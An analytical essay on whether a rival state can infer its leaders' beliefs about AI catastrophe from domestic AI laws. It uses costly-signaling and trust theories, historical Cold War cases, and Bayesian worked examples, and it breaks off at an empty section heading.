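# Do domestic AI rules show what leaders believe, or only the pressure on them?

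## What a rival government wants to know, and how AI rules come about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to regulate it at home by requiring developers to register, obtain licences, test their models or report incidents. They write these rules for their own companies and voters, but foreign governments study the rules too, because they are among the few public acts that might show how a state's leaders think about the technology. However, many people help shape a law, and the leaders may not be the ones who wanted it.

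Suppose a state has just passed a law on frontier AI, and a minister in a rival government asks an analyst whether that state would show restraint if the two countries were racing to build more powerful systems. *Restraint* means slowing, limiting or securing AI development in ways that weaken a state's own position in the race. If the analyst wrongly answers yes, her government may ease off and fall behind a rival that never meant to slow down. If she wrongly answers no, it may rush to keep up with a rival that was ready to stop. Miles Brundage worries about such a rush in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He expects those who fear being outcompeted by a foreign military or company to cut more corners on safety unless people find credible ways to show that their AI work threatens nobody.

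The analyst might learn about three separate things from the law. The first is the *risk belief* of the top decision-makers, meaning how likely they think advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Top decision-makers are the few people who would decide how the state acts in a race, such as a president, a party leader and their closest advisers. The second is whether those people *wish to cooperate*, meaning they would rather see both states hold back than see their own state win. The third is *domestic pressure*, meaning anything voters, organised groups, donors and legislators do to make a rule more or less attractive to a leader, regardless of what the leader believes.

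Leaders with very different beliefs about AI can sign the same rule. Suppose a legislature passes a bill that forbids companies to train very large models without a licence, and consider three invented presidents who must decide whether to sign it. President Adler puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five and would gladly stop AI development if the rival did too. He signs. President Brandt accepts the same odds, but she trusts her own engineers far more than the rival's and concludes that her country must develop the most advanced AI first. She signs because licensing lets her agencies closely monitor the companies she is counting on. President Costa thinks the talk of catastrophe is nonsense, but he signs because the election is eight months away and two thirds of voters want the bill.

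Now the rival proposes a mutual slowdown. Adler accepts. Brandt refuses, or accepts and cheats. Costa could go either way, because he does not fear the technology but has no particular wish to pay for a race, and he will look at the polls. The law's text is identical in all three cases, so the analyst cannot use it to predict which response the rival will get. A fourth president, Dahl, is as frightened as Adler but vetoes the bill because her party's donors hate it. An analyst who took the lack of a law as a sign that she was not worried would badly misjudge her.

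### How a rule can pass without a leader's conviction

Somebody had to write the bill and build support for it before Costa saw it and signed it. Political scientists often describe that work with the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Sabatier and Christopher Weible set out in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007). An *advocacy coalition* is a set of people from several organisations who share policy beliefs and work together over years to turn them into law.

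Sabatier assumes that modern policy is so complicated that people must specialise to have any influence. The specialists in a given subject and territory, such as water policy in California, include legislators, agency officials, leaders of interest groups, researchers and journalists. He expects them to form two to five coalitions, and he follows their contest over a decade or more. The beliefs that hold a coalition together hardly change in that time, but the balance of resources does, typically after a shock such as a recession, a change of government or a disaster. The resources he lists are allies in office, public opinion, information, supporters who will turn out, money and skilful leadership.

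In this picture, coalitions are often trying to win the president over. The bill reflects the coalition's convictions, and the president only signs it. But Sabatier also notes that coalitions try to put their own people into office through elections and appointments. If one of those people becomes the leader, the law does express what the leader thinks. So the framework doesn't settle the analyst's question, but it gives her a reason to check whether the leader belongs to the coalition behind the law.

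Members of a coalition can also support the same policy for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to credit them all with one belief. Sabatier describes research on protected areas in California's coastal waters, where recreational and commercial fishers jointly opposed the protected areas but disagreed about what had caused the problem. Supporters of an AI licensing law could likewise have unrelated reasons, such as concern about extinction, jobs, or what chatbots tell children.

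Coalitions are only one way that rules come about. A *legislative entrepreneur*, a legislator who puts unusual effort into drafting a measure, building support for it and passing it, can carry a bill that would otherwise have died in committee. Drawing on the political scientist John Kingdon and later studies of policy entrepreneurs, Sabatier argues that events may dispose a political system to change, but it usually takes a skilful individual to bring the change about. Public opinion works through elections, since voters can reward politicians who back a popular rule and replace those who do not. A company may also support a rule because it hurts competitors more. For example, a large developer with a big compliance department can easily afford a licence that a start-up cannot.

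None of these routes requires the leader to have a view about catastrophe, and politicians who do have views sometimes set them aside. Sabatier reports a study by Daniel Nohrstedt in which political actors gave up some core policy beliefs in exchange for party unity and votes. He also reports that material self-interest matters more in groups with an economic stake than in groups with an ideological purpose, which is a reason to check who funded a campaign as well as who spoke for it.

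The number of people who have to agree also matters. Sabatier contrasts the United States, where a major reform must pass many veto points and so needs an unusually large majority, with centralised parliamentary systems such as Britain's and with authoritarian states ruled by a minority. A law that needed a very broad majority probably attracted supporters with quite different motives, in which case the president's own belief is a small part of the explanation. Where a handful of people decide, the rule should be closer to their preferences, although they too may have to answer to others.

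### Costly signals and reassurance

A rival government can't find out whether a president fears AI by asking, because a president who only wants the rival to slow down would give the same answer. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. They look instead for *costly signals*, actions that tell an observer something because a state with other aims would lose too much by taking them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the action has to be costly for a *dishonest* sender, while an honest one may lose nothing by it.

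Yoder studies reassurance, in which one state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible, so that the other will not take costly steps against it. A state can do this in two classic ways. It can tie its hands, for instance with a public promise that would embarrass its leader if she broke it. An honest leader never suffers that embarrassment, because she intends to keep the promise. Or the state can sink costs by spending something now that it can never recover, a loss that honest and dishonest leaders both bear.

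Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classified the costs of signaling by whether the sender pays now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward. This gives four kinds of cost, of which earlier writers had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made signals more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

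Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the amount? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
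| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting tools for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: the sender can offset some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, alternative design principles |

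Licensing and registration appear under sunk costs, so the law on the analyst's desk is a costly signal under this scheme. That is partly reasonable, but the list treats the state as one actor with one budget and one set of aims. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner do separate companies from the state, and they warn that "not all signals are intentional", but they do not separate a president from the legislators who sent her the bill. Developers pay most of the cost of a licensing rule, and the legislature chose to impose it. The president may have given up nothing, and may even have gained from it.

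An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a president loses 3 points, on whatever scale she uses, by signing the law, because it will slow her country's companies. A president who fears a catastrophe values the extra safety at 5 points, so she comes out 2 ahead and signs. A president without that fear values it at 0, so she would lose 3 and refuses. An observer who sees a signature can tell which of them is in office. Now suppose the law is popular, and signing it also gains the president 4 points with voters. The fearful president comes out 6 ahead and the unafraid one 1 ahead, so both sign. The observer can no longer tell them apart, even though the law slows the companies as much as before.

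In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) find a different weakness in sunk costs. They use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a promise by the United States not to use superior AI to threaten the survival of other states, and ask which signals could make that promise believable. Sunk costs do poorly because a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack while it builds up its strength, so it will accept the same costs. This argument concerns aggressive intentions and doesn't simply carry over to fear of catastrophe. Still, a real cost can fail to inform an analyst in two ways, because a state with bad aims may accept it deliberately and a leader with no particular aims may sign a rule because voters reward her for it.

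Foreign observers sometimes treat a country's separate actors as one. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's work on how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The researchers treated the private firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If observers can attribute a company's game-playing program to the state, they can surely read a law signed by the president as the work of a single actor.

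Yoder notes that an observer often cannot tell which issue motivated another government's action. China's push for control in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, shipping or national identity, and the United States cares a great deal about some of these and very little about others. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with two unknowns. An AI law is ambiguous in the same way, and a government that wants to calm a rival has an incentive to exploit this by presenting a law it passed to protect jobs or children as proof of a shared fear of catastrophe.

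### Three readings of the same law

The analyst could defend any of three positions to her minister.

On the *belief reading*, rules show what leaders think. Frontier AI promises wealth and military power, so a government that slows its own companies is giving up something it wants, and the natural explanation is fear. Observers may well reason this way. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. But a reputation can be wrong. The belief reading is right only if a leader without that fear, in the same office and facing the same voters and legislature, would have refused the rule.

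On the *pressure reading*, AI rules show only the domestic pressure on leaders. Coalitions, entrepreneurs, voters and companies are enough to explain the law, so it doesn't show what the leader believes. The word "only" is the weak point, because leaders under pressure still make choices. They can veto a bill, weaken it, delay it, or ask for more than anyone demanded, and an attentive observer might learn something about their beliefs from which of these they do. Whether those choices are clear enough evidence to use is a factual question, and the answer could differ between countries.

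On the *constraint reading*, the dispute over leaders' beliefs doesn't matter. The minister asked what the rival will do, and a licensing rule that stops a dangerous training run does so whether the president backed it out of fear or because of unpopularity. A rule that came from political pressure might even be more reliable. Patell and Guest note that a state's intentions can change with its personnel, whereas a law with a strong coalition behind it may outlast several presidents. But in a race, leaders look for exemptions, lax enforcement or repeal, and a leader who never shared the fear has less reason to resist doing so. The licence requirement binds President Costa as tightly as President Adler so long as Costa cannot find a way around it.

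## When a domestic choice can reveal a state's aims abroad

Governments were drawing conclusions from each other's domestic politics long before anyone regulated AI. In his 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that "security seekers", states that want to be safe and have no aggressive aims, can usually make their motives known. He thought open politics helps them because foreigners can watch how a government behaves at home. According to Goldfien and colleagues, he expected foreigners to consider how moderate a government's ideology is and how it treats minorities, since a government that bullies a weak minority might well do the same to a weak neighbour.

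Kydd mentioned domestic choices only in passing. Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus, who also wrote the 2023 study of leaders' reputations, developed the idea into a full theory in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (*American Political Science Review*, 2026). If a rival can learn anything about a state's aims from an AI law, their theory should explain how.

### The trust problem

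McManus and her coauthors start from a standard model of distrust. Two states, A and B, will soon face an important choice, such as whether to keep to an arms control treaty (cooperate) or cheat on it (defect). Each state is either a security seeker or *greedy*, and knows only its own type. The types differ in how much they gain by defecting when the other state cooperates. The table shows A's payoffs, using the values from the paper's illustrations.

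| Outcome | Security-seeking A | Greedy A |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| A cheats B | −0.1 (L) | 1.5 (H) |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| B cheats A | −0.9 (−k) | −0.9 (−k) |

A greedy state defects whatever its partner does, because defecting gives it a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.9 if the partner defects. A security seeker prefers to cooperate if its partner cooperates and to defect if its partner defects.

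Suppose A is a security seeker and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is one too. If B cooperates only when it is a security seeker, A can expect −0.33 from cooperating (0.3 × 1, minus 0.7 × 0.9) and −0.03 from defecting. So A defects, although it would much rather have peace. With these payoffs, A would cooperate only if it put the chance at 45 per cent or more. B makes the same calculation about A, and A knows this, so A also has to worry that B will defect out of fear even if B is peaceful.

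The states then play two rounds. In the first, each can make a gesture, such as dismantling some missiles, and in the second they face a more important choice. If they trust each other moderately at the start, security seekers make the gesture and greedy states don't. Each side then learns which type the other is, and two security seekers go on to cooperate. If trust is very high, a greedy state also makes the gesture, so that it can cheat a trusting partner later. If trust is very low, neither state makes the gesture and neither learns anything about the other, so two rivals might never find out that both are tired of their rivalry.

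### Correlation and payoff independence

McManus and her coauthors suggest that a government in this position can make its first gesture at home. This works only if its preferences on some domestic issue are correlated with its preferences abroad. Often they are not. Foreigners learn nothing about a state's foreign policy from its speed limits, for example. Where a correlation exists, it is imperfect, and observers may disagree about its direction. If a Turkish government expands the role of Islam in public life, European analysts will probably expect less cooperation from it, while analysts in Islamist states may expect more. In the model, a moderate correlation is enough to build trust, and observers learn more from a stronger one. The government could choose a policy it dislikes to impress foreigners, but it would then have to live with that policy.

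The other requirement is *payoff independence*, or how little a state's gains and losses from a choice depend on what its rival does. Land use and welfare reform score high, since foreign governments hardly affect the results. Press freedom is in the middle, because a foreign government can run influence campaigns in a newly free press. Cutting arms scores low. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, domestic choices are attractive because they can reveal something about a state's intentions without letting an untrustworthy rival exploit it.

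The model measures independence with a number, β, that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the payoffs are those in the table. At 1, cooperating is worth 1 to a security seeker and defecting is worth −0.1, no matter what B does. Between those extremes, one can treat A's payoff as a weighted average of the two cases. If A is certain that B will exploit it, cooperating is then worth β − (1 − β)k, and defecting is worth βL. Cooperating is the better choice when

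$$\beta > \frac{k}{1+k-L}$$

With k = 0.9 and L = −0.1, the right-hand side is 0.9/2, or 0.45. When β is 0.45, both options are worth −0.045. When β is 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.24 and defecting is worth −0.06, so a security-seeking A will adopt the policy even if it is sure that B is hostile.

This 0.45 matches the 45 per cent chance that A needed earlier because a share of the payoff that B can't affect has the same effect in the algebra as a chance that B will cooperate. Independence can therefore substitute for trust. If both states have choices above the threshold, then in the model they can build trust however suspicious they are at first.

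Independence also deprives greedy states of an excuse. A state that refuses to cut its arsenal can say it was afraid of being cheated, but it can't say that about refusing to release a dissident. Domestic gestures can also be large, because above the independence threshold a security seeker is willing to make the choice it really prefers, however important that choice is. An arms reduction has to be big enough to reveal a state's aims but small enough to be safe, which is hard to get right between enemies.

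### The Soviet Union and South Korea

McManus and her coauthors apply the theory to the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 believing that the Soviet Union would lie and cheat to get its way, and his officials thought it had broken every arms agreement it had signed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, badly wanted to spend less on defence, but cutting arms unilaterally would have raised security concerns at home.

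Gorbachev's domestic policies didn't have this problem. In 1986 he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. *Glasnost*, his policy of openness, brought something close to freedom of speech, and Soviet leaders expected it to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient whether or not the West responded. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

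Kydd, in a later book, called that treaty the first important costly signal of peaceful Soviet intentions. McManus and her coauthors reply that the domestic reforms had started the process earlier. They show convincingly that Western officials paid attention to the reforms, but the timing fits their theory less neatly. The visa figures run past the signing of the treaty in 1987, and a senior CIA analyst whom they quote dated the decisive change to late 1988, after a Communist Party conference and a purge of conservatives, which is too late to explain the treaty. Gorbachev also made real concessions in the missile talks themselves, such as dropping the link to American missile defence, and it is hard to say how much the reforms influenced those talks.

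South Korea is a stranger example. When Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961, an American intelligence estimate could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent, because he had once had Communist ties. The United States withheld recognition and aid. Park cracked down on Communists and started an authoritarian programme of economic modernisation. By October the American ambassador was sending home enthusiastic reports, and before the end of the year Park was a guest at the White House. His policies were not liberal, but the United States wanted an anti-Communist ally, and the crackdown convinced American officials that he was one.

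McManus and her coauthors classify Park's choices as highly independent because he would enjoy their domestic benefits whatever Washington did. That seems a little generous, because Park also wanted American support, and his government believed that looking anti-Communist would secure it. He therefore had a good reason to arrest Communists even if he privately had nothing against them. His later conduct, which included sending troops to Vietnam, suggests that the Americans judged him correctly, but they couldn't have known that in October 1961.

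### Which domestic choices inform observers

In their 2023 study, Goldfien and colleagues examined which domestic choices deserve an observer's attention. They studied *resolve*, a leader's willingness to use military force, so their results don't directly concern restraint. They start with Reagan's decision in August 1981 to fire 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision", and Soviet officials reportedly told the Speaker of the House that they were impressed.

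How much observers can learn from such a choice depends on two properties. One is *cost similarity*, how closely the leader's costs at home resemble those in an international crisis. Shooting protesters and going to war both kill people, so a leader who can tolerate the first can probably tolerate the second. The other is *salience*, how much the leader cares about the domestic matter compared with foreign policy. A president who expects more crises has a reason to act tougher than he is, because a reputation for toughness will help him later. But a president whom protesters may soon overthrow is unlikely to be thinking about how he looks to foreign intelligence services. In the model, observers learn nothing from a choice unless both properties reach a minimum level. Above those levels, more of one can make up for less of the other.

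Goldfien and colleagues gave survey respondents descriptions of an imaginary leader's past and asked how likely the leader was to stand firm in a coming crisis. Violently suppressing protests raised the respondents' estimates as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis. Staging a coup also raised them, as did bargaining hard over health care reform. The general pattern held in a supplementary experiment, but no single domestic choice had as large an effect as a past crisis. The experiments measure what people infer about a leader, so they can't show that the inferences are correct.

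An analyst can adapt the test to AI by asking whether a rule made the leader accept the downsides of restraint: a smaller lead over the rival, lost revenue and angry companies. A cap on the size of training runs would bring all three. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as software would bring almost none of them, so a leader's support for it is very weak evidence of how she would behave in a race.

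The argument from salience is harder to apply to AI rules. Leaders do act sincerely when a domestic matter is important to them, but an AI bill may be important to a president mainly because of the next election. President Costa was completely sincere when he signed the licensing bill with an election coming, but his decision revealed how much he wanted to stay in office.

### How well an AI rule fits the theory

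Gorbachev and Park chose their own policies, and the 2026 model assumes that every government's decision-makers respond to a domestic problem by choosing the option they prefer and bearing the consequences. But a president who signs a coalition's bill did not choose its contents, and the people who did won't decide how the country behaves in an AI race. An executive order that nobody had asked for would resemble Gorbachev's reforms much more than a popular statute would.

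Even a leader who writes her own AI rules may find that their payoffs depend heavily on what a rival does. A requirement to report serious incidents creates some paperwork for companies and gives a foreign competitor almost no advantage, so its payoff depends on the rival nearly as little as that of land reform. The payoff of a cap on training runs depends on the rival much more. Both countries lose some time if the rival adopts a cap too, but if the rival carries on without one, the cap may give it the lead.

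The benefits of a cap also depend on what the rival does. A leader who fears an AI catastrophe can use a cap to protect her country from its own companies' mistakes, but a system built abroad could cause the same catastrophe. This makes frontier AI unlike most dangerous industries. A country that closes a badly run chemical plant, for example, is safer whether or not its neighbours close theirs.

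Suppose, for illustration, that a cap on training has a β of 0.2. A leader who wants mutual restraint but expects the rival to carry on would get −0.52 from imposing the cap and −0.02 from doing nothing. She therefore does nothing, and the rival can't learn anything about her from that choice. The rival would be wrong to conclude that she is greedy, because her expectation that it will carry on is enough to explain her inaction, and independence is supposed to rule out that explanation.

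The other values are probably too gentle for an AI race. With k at 0.9, being cheated is a little less bad than mutual cooperation is good. Someone who believes that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others would choose a far larger number. If k is 9, the independence threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.89, and hardly any serious restriction on AI development would pass it. (McManus and her coauthors write that the threshold falls as the cost of being exploited rises, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

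The theory runs into a trade-off with AI rules. The rules with the most independent benefits, such as incident reporting, resemble ordinary consumer protection, and a government determined to win a race could readily adopt them. A frightened leader may feel unable to risk the rules that most resemble restraint in a race. If a leader did impose a strict cap on her own initiative while the rival was still racing, that would be strong evidence about her, but an analyst shouldn't expect to see it often. Rules between the two might be more useful in practice, such as compulsory safety tests that delay each new model by a few weeks. A delay that short would annoy the companies but probably wouldn't lose a race.

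Even if a domestic rule reveals what a leader believes about AI risk, it may not reveal the state's type, because the types in the model are rankings of outcomes and a risk belief doesn't fix the ranking. A security seeker puts mutual cooperation first, and a greedy state puts cheating its partner first. President Brandt is as frightened as President Adler, but she is greedy in the model's terms because she wants her own country to develop the most advanced AI first. Costa isn't frightened at all, but if he sees no point in paying for a race, he may rank the outcomes in the same order as Adler.

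Greater fear of AI could make a leader less cooperative, because the more dangerous she thinks the technology is, the worse it looks to let a careless rival build it first. An analyst who has established that a leader fears AI would still need to know two things that a domestic licensing law doesn't show: how competent she thinks the rival is, and whether she believes the two countries could check each other's compliance with a slowdown.

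### Rosato's objection

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, would regard much of this effort as wasted. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argues that neither the domestic characteristics of great powers nor their behaviour is a reliable guide to their intentions, by which he means their plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He sets out his reasons in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article.

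He first argues that even in an open democracy, only a few people know such plans, and they can lie about them if asked. This is a problem for Kydd's idea that open politics helps outsiders judge a state's aims. Outsiders can learn a lot about a committee's members from a televised hearing on an AI bill, but they can't see the president's instructions to her national security staff.

Rosato also does not think observers can get around the secrecy by studying what kind of state they face. Historians with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even knowing the answer might not help much, because a state that only wants security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Brandt reasons similarly about AI.

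In his view, behaviour is no better a guide to a state's intentions. Great powers rarely make meaningful arms cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. They also have good reasons to mislead each other: an aggressor wants to seem peaceful until it is ready, while a peaceful state may want to seem fierce. Intentions can also change, such as when a new leader takes over, so even a correct reading may soon be out of date.

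Four scholars, including Charles Glaser and Kydd, answered Rosato in the same journal a year later. Their reply, *Correspondence* (2015), addressed whether great powers can discern intentions at all. Glaser and Kydd had both argued in earlier books that costly signals can reveal peaceful motives. Giving up weapons, for example, is a greater loss to a government that plans to conquer its neighbours than to one that doesn't. Kydd also held that security seekers can in principle find a gesture of the right size for any starting level of trust.

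Rosato's point about vulnerability weakens that reply somewhat, since a gesture of the right size may be very hard to find between bitter rivals. It is a much weaker objection to the 2026 theory, because releasing Sakharov, for example, did not leave the Soviet Union open to attack. McManus and her coauthors also rest their case on particular choices, such as how to respond to a wave of protests, and put little weight on broad characteristics that rarely change, such as being a democracy. The salience argument of Goldfien and colleagues is a reasonable answer to the problem of deception in some cases, because a government can fake a speech about peace more easily than a transformation of its own economy.

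In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato still maintains that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions. He devotes a chapter to the end of the Cold War, the case that McManus and her coauthors later used against this kind of pessimism. There is also some evidence that good signals can fail because of the people who receive them. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of costly signals and motivated reasoning that draws on the Iran nuclear deal, found that the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. A rule might therefore persuade the doves in a rival government but not the hawks.

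Much of the disagreement concerns how sure an observer needs to be. Rosato denies that states can be *confident* about each other's intentions, but an analyst could accept this and still think that a domestic rule should move her estimate from 30 to 45 per cent. With the payoffs in the table, that change would be enough to make a security seeker cooperate instead of defect. But the trust a state needs rises with the harm it would suffer from being cheated, by the same formula as the independence threshold. If k is 9, a security seeker should cooperate only if its trust reaches 89 per cent. A government that expects to lose everything if it loses the AI race would need something close to the confidence that Rosato says states can never have.

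## How far a rule should change the estimate, and how observers get it wrong

An analyst who accepts that a domestic rule can be evidence still has to decide whether it should move her estimate by five percentage points or fifty. To decide using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she has to judge how probable the rule would be if the leader feared an AI catastrophe and how probable it would be if the leader didn't.

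### One president, with and without pressure

Suppose the rival state has a new president about whom the analyst knows little. Call the president *concerned* if she thinks a catastrophe likely enough to want a licensing law for that reason alone. Adler, Brandt and Dahl are concerned in this sense, and Costa isn't. The analyst puts the chance that the new president is concerned at 0.30, which is the same as odds of 3 to 7. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

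Then the president enacts a licensing law. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing this if she is concerned, divided by the probability of seeing it if she isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by that ratio to get the new odds. With C for "concerned" and R for "enacts the rule":

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

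Suppose first that there is no domestic pressure for the law. A concerned president might enact it with probability 0.60, since other work may get in the way. An unconcerned president has little reason to enact it, so her probability is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12. Odds of 3 to 7 become 36 to 7, and the estimate rises from 0.30 to 36/43, or about 0.84.

Now suppose voters and organised groups are demanding the law. A concerned president enacts it with probability 0.90, and an unconcerned president who wants to be re-elected enacts it with probability 0.70. The ratio is only 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29. The odds become 27 to 49, and the estimate rises to 0.36.

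The concerned president is more likely to enact the law in the second case than in the first, yet the law is much weaker evidence that she is concerned. Observers can easily go wrong by reasoning that a concerned leader would surely have signed, and she did sign, so she is probably concerned. They are using the 0.90 chance that a concerned president signs and overlooking the 0.70 chance that an unconcerned one does too.

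Often the analyst won't know whether there was any pressure. If she thinks pressure and no pressure are equally likely, she averages the two cases. A concerned president then enacts the law with probability 0.75 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.375, so the ratio is 2 and the estimate that the president is concerned rises from 0.30 to 0.46. This is closer to the estimate with pressure (0.36) than to the one without it (0.84) because laws are much more common under pressure. With the 0.30 prior, a law passes 76 per cent of the time with pressure and about 22 per cent of the time without it, so an analyst who sees a law and knows nothing else should put the chance of pressure at 78 per cent.

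She can also learn from a refusal. If the public demands the law and the president won't enact it, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.30, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 1 to 7 and lowers the estimate to 0.13. So under pressure, a refusal lowers the estimate by 17 points, while enacting the law raises it by only 6.

Finally, donors and companies may be fighting the law. A concerned president might then enact it with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.02. The ratio is 15, so enacting the law raises the estimate that the president is concerned to 0.87. If she backs down, the estimate falls only to 0.23, because most concerned presidents would have backed down too. Dahl's veto is an example of this case, so it should have only slightly lowered estimates of how worried she was.

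| What the analyst sees | Probability if concerned | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate (from 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, pressure against it | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Rule, no pressure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Rule, pressure unknown | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Rule, pressure for it | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| No rule, pressure against it | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
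| No rule, no pressure | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| No rule, pressure for it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a single president, and there is no point in arguing over 0.60 versus 0.65. The analyst's judgement matters most for the probability that an unconcerned leader gives in. If unconcerned presidents give in 70 per cent of the time, a law under pressure yields an estimate of 0.36. If they give in 30 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0.56, and if they give in 90 per cent of the time, it is 0.30, unchanged from before the law. The probability of giving in is higher when an election is imminent or the legislature has enough votes to override a veto, and probably lower when the president is in her last term.

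### When discounting is a mistake

Lowering the estimate from 0.84 to 0.36 after learning about the pressure is an example of *discounting*, which means giving one cause of an act less weight because we know another sufficient cause is present. The calculation assumed that pressure is as likely under an unconcerned president as under a concerned one, which can easily be false in real politics.

A president who is concerned about AI might have helped create the pressure herself. She gives speeches about the danger, publishes a frightening report and encourages friendly groups to campaign, then appears to give in to a demand she helped produce. Or the same events might alarm both leaders and voters, as a run of incidents involving AI agents did in 2026. In both cases, pressure accompanies concern among leaders, so an analyst is wrong to treat it purely as a rival explanation for the rule.

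Suppose that pressure arises with probability 0.8 if the president is concerned and 0.3 if she isn't. Pressure is then evidence of her concern, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, and observing it should raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.53. The law multiplies the odds by the same small factor of 1.29 as before, which raises the estimate to 0.60. An analyst who used the same facts but assumed that pressure was unrelated to her concern would reach only 0.36.

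If the law passes without pressure in this world, the law is strong evidence of concern, with its ratio of 12, but the public calm is evidence against it, since a concerned president would probably have had an alarmed public too. Multiplying 12 by the calm's ratio of 0.2/0.7 gives 3.43, the same as the law and the pressure gave together, so the estimate is again 0.60. The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows that the discount for pressure can disappear altogether. An analyst could spend months finding out whether there was a campaign for the law and learn nothing more about what the president believes.

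Pressure can also be more likely under an unconcerned president, because campaigners sometimes organise when the government is ignoring them and may relax when they think the president is on their side. If pressure arises with probability 0.3 under a concerned president and 0.8 under an unconcerned one, a law passed under pressure leaves the estimate at 0.17, well below where it began. The estimate falls because the pressure is strong evidence that the president is unconcerned, which outweighs the slight evidence of concern from the law itself.

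In the shared-events case, an analyst can count the same accident twice. She will probably raise her estimate of the president's concern when she reads about a serious AI accident, and she may raise it again for the same reason when she later sees angry voters. Once she knows about the accident, public anger is new evidence only if, given the accident, it is more likely under a concerned president than under an unconcerned one. After a widely reported disaster, voters will be angry whoever is in office, so the analyst should start from her higher, post-accident estimate and discount the law as usual.

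To choose among these versions, an observer needs to know something about the order of events. A president who was warning about catastrophe before the campaign began may have helped start it, but one who first mentioned the subject a week after a bad poll probably didn't.

### How people divide the credit between causes

People weigh causes against each other even if they have never seen a likelihood ratio. In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people discount a cause when other plausible causes are also present. DiVitto and McArthur (1978), who studied how children explain behaviour, regarded this as a more complex inference than noticing which causes and effects occur together.

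Kelley's companion idea, the *augmentation principle*, is that observers infer a stronger motive when someone acts despite a drawback or an obstacle. A president who signs an AI law while her donors threaten to leave her looks more convinced than one who faces no such threat.

Experiments on these principles had given inconsistent results, and James Anderson thought differences in method might be the reason. In *Augmentation, Single Causation, Discounting, and Minimum Causation in Attributions*, he therefore tested them within one framework and measured how certain people were about the cause of an event. They were most certain under augmentation, less certain when there was a single cause, and least certain under discounting. The table's estimates of 0.87, 0.84 and 0.36 are in the same order, so on this evidence people intuitively adjust their judgments in the right direction, at least in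 simple cases where the causes are laid out for them.

The instincts can still mislead an analyst, because augmentation doesn't always hold. If an unconcerned president would defy her donors with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 10, and a law passed against opposition becomes slightly weaker evidence than one that nobody opposed. This could happen if presidents who take on the AI companies tend to have some other strong motive, such as a feud with a company's owner.

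Discounting goes wrong more often, I suspect, because "plausible" is such a low bar.

Observers can find a plausible source of pressure behind almost any law, but they should give the law much less weight as evidence of a leader's beliefs only when that pressure would have been enough to move a leader who didn't care. Suppose a poll shows that most voters favour AI regulation, but hardly any of them would change their vote over it. An unconcerned president can ignore them, so her probability of enacting the law stays near 0.05 and the analyst's estimate should stay near 0.84.

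### Seeing one mind behind a government

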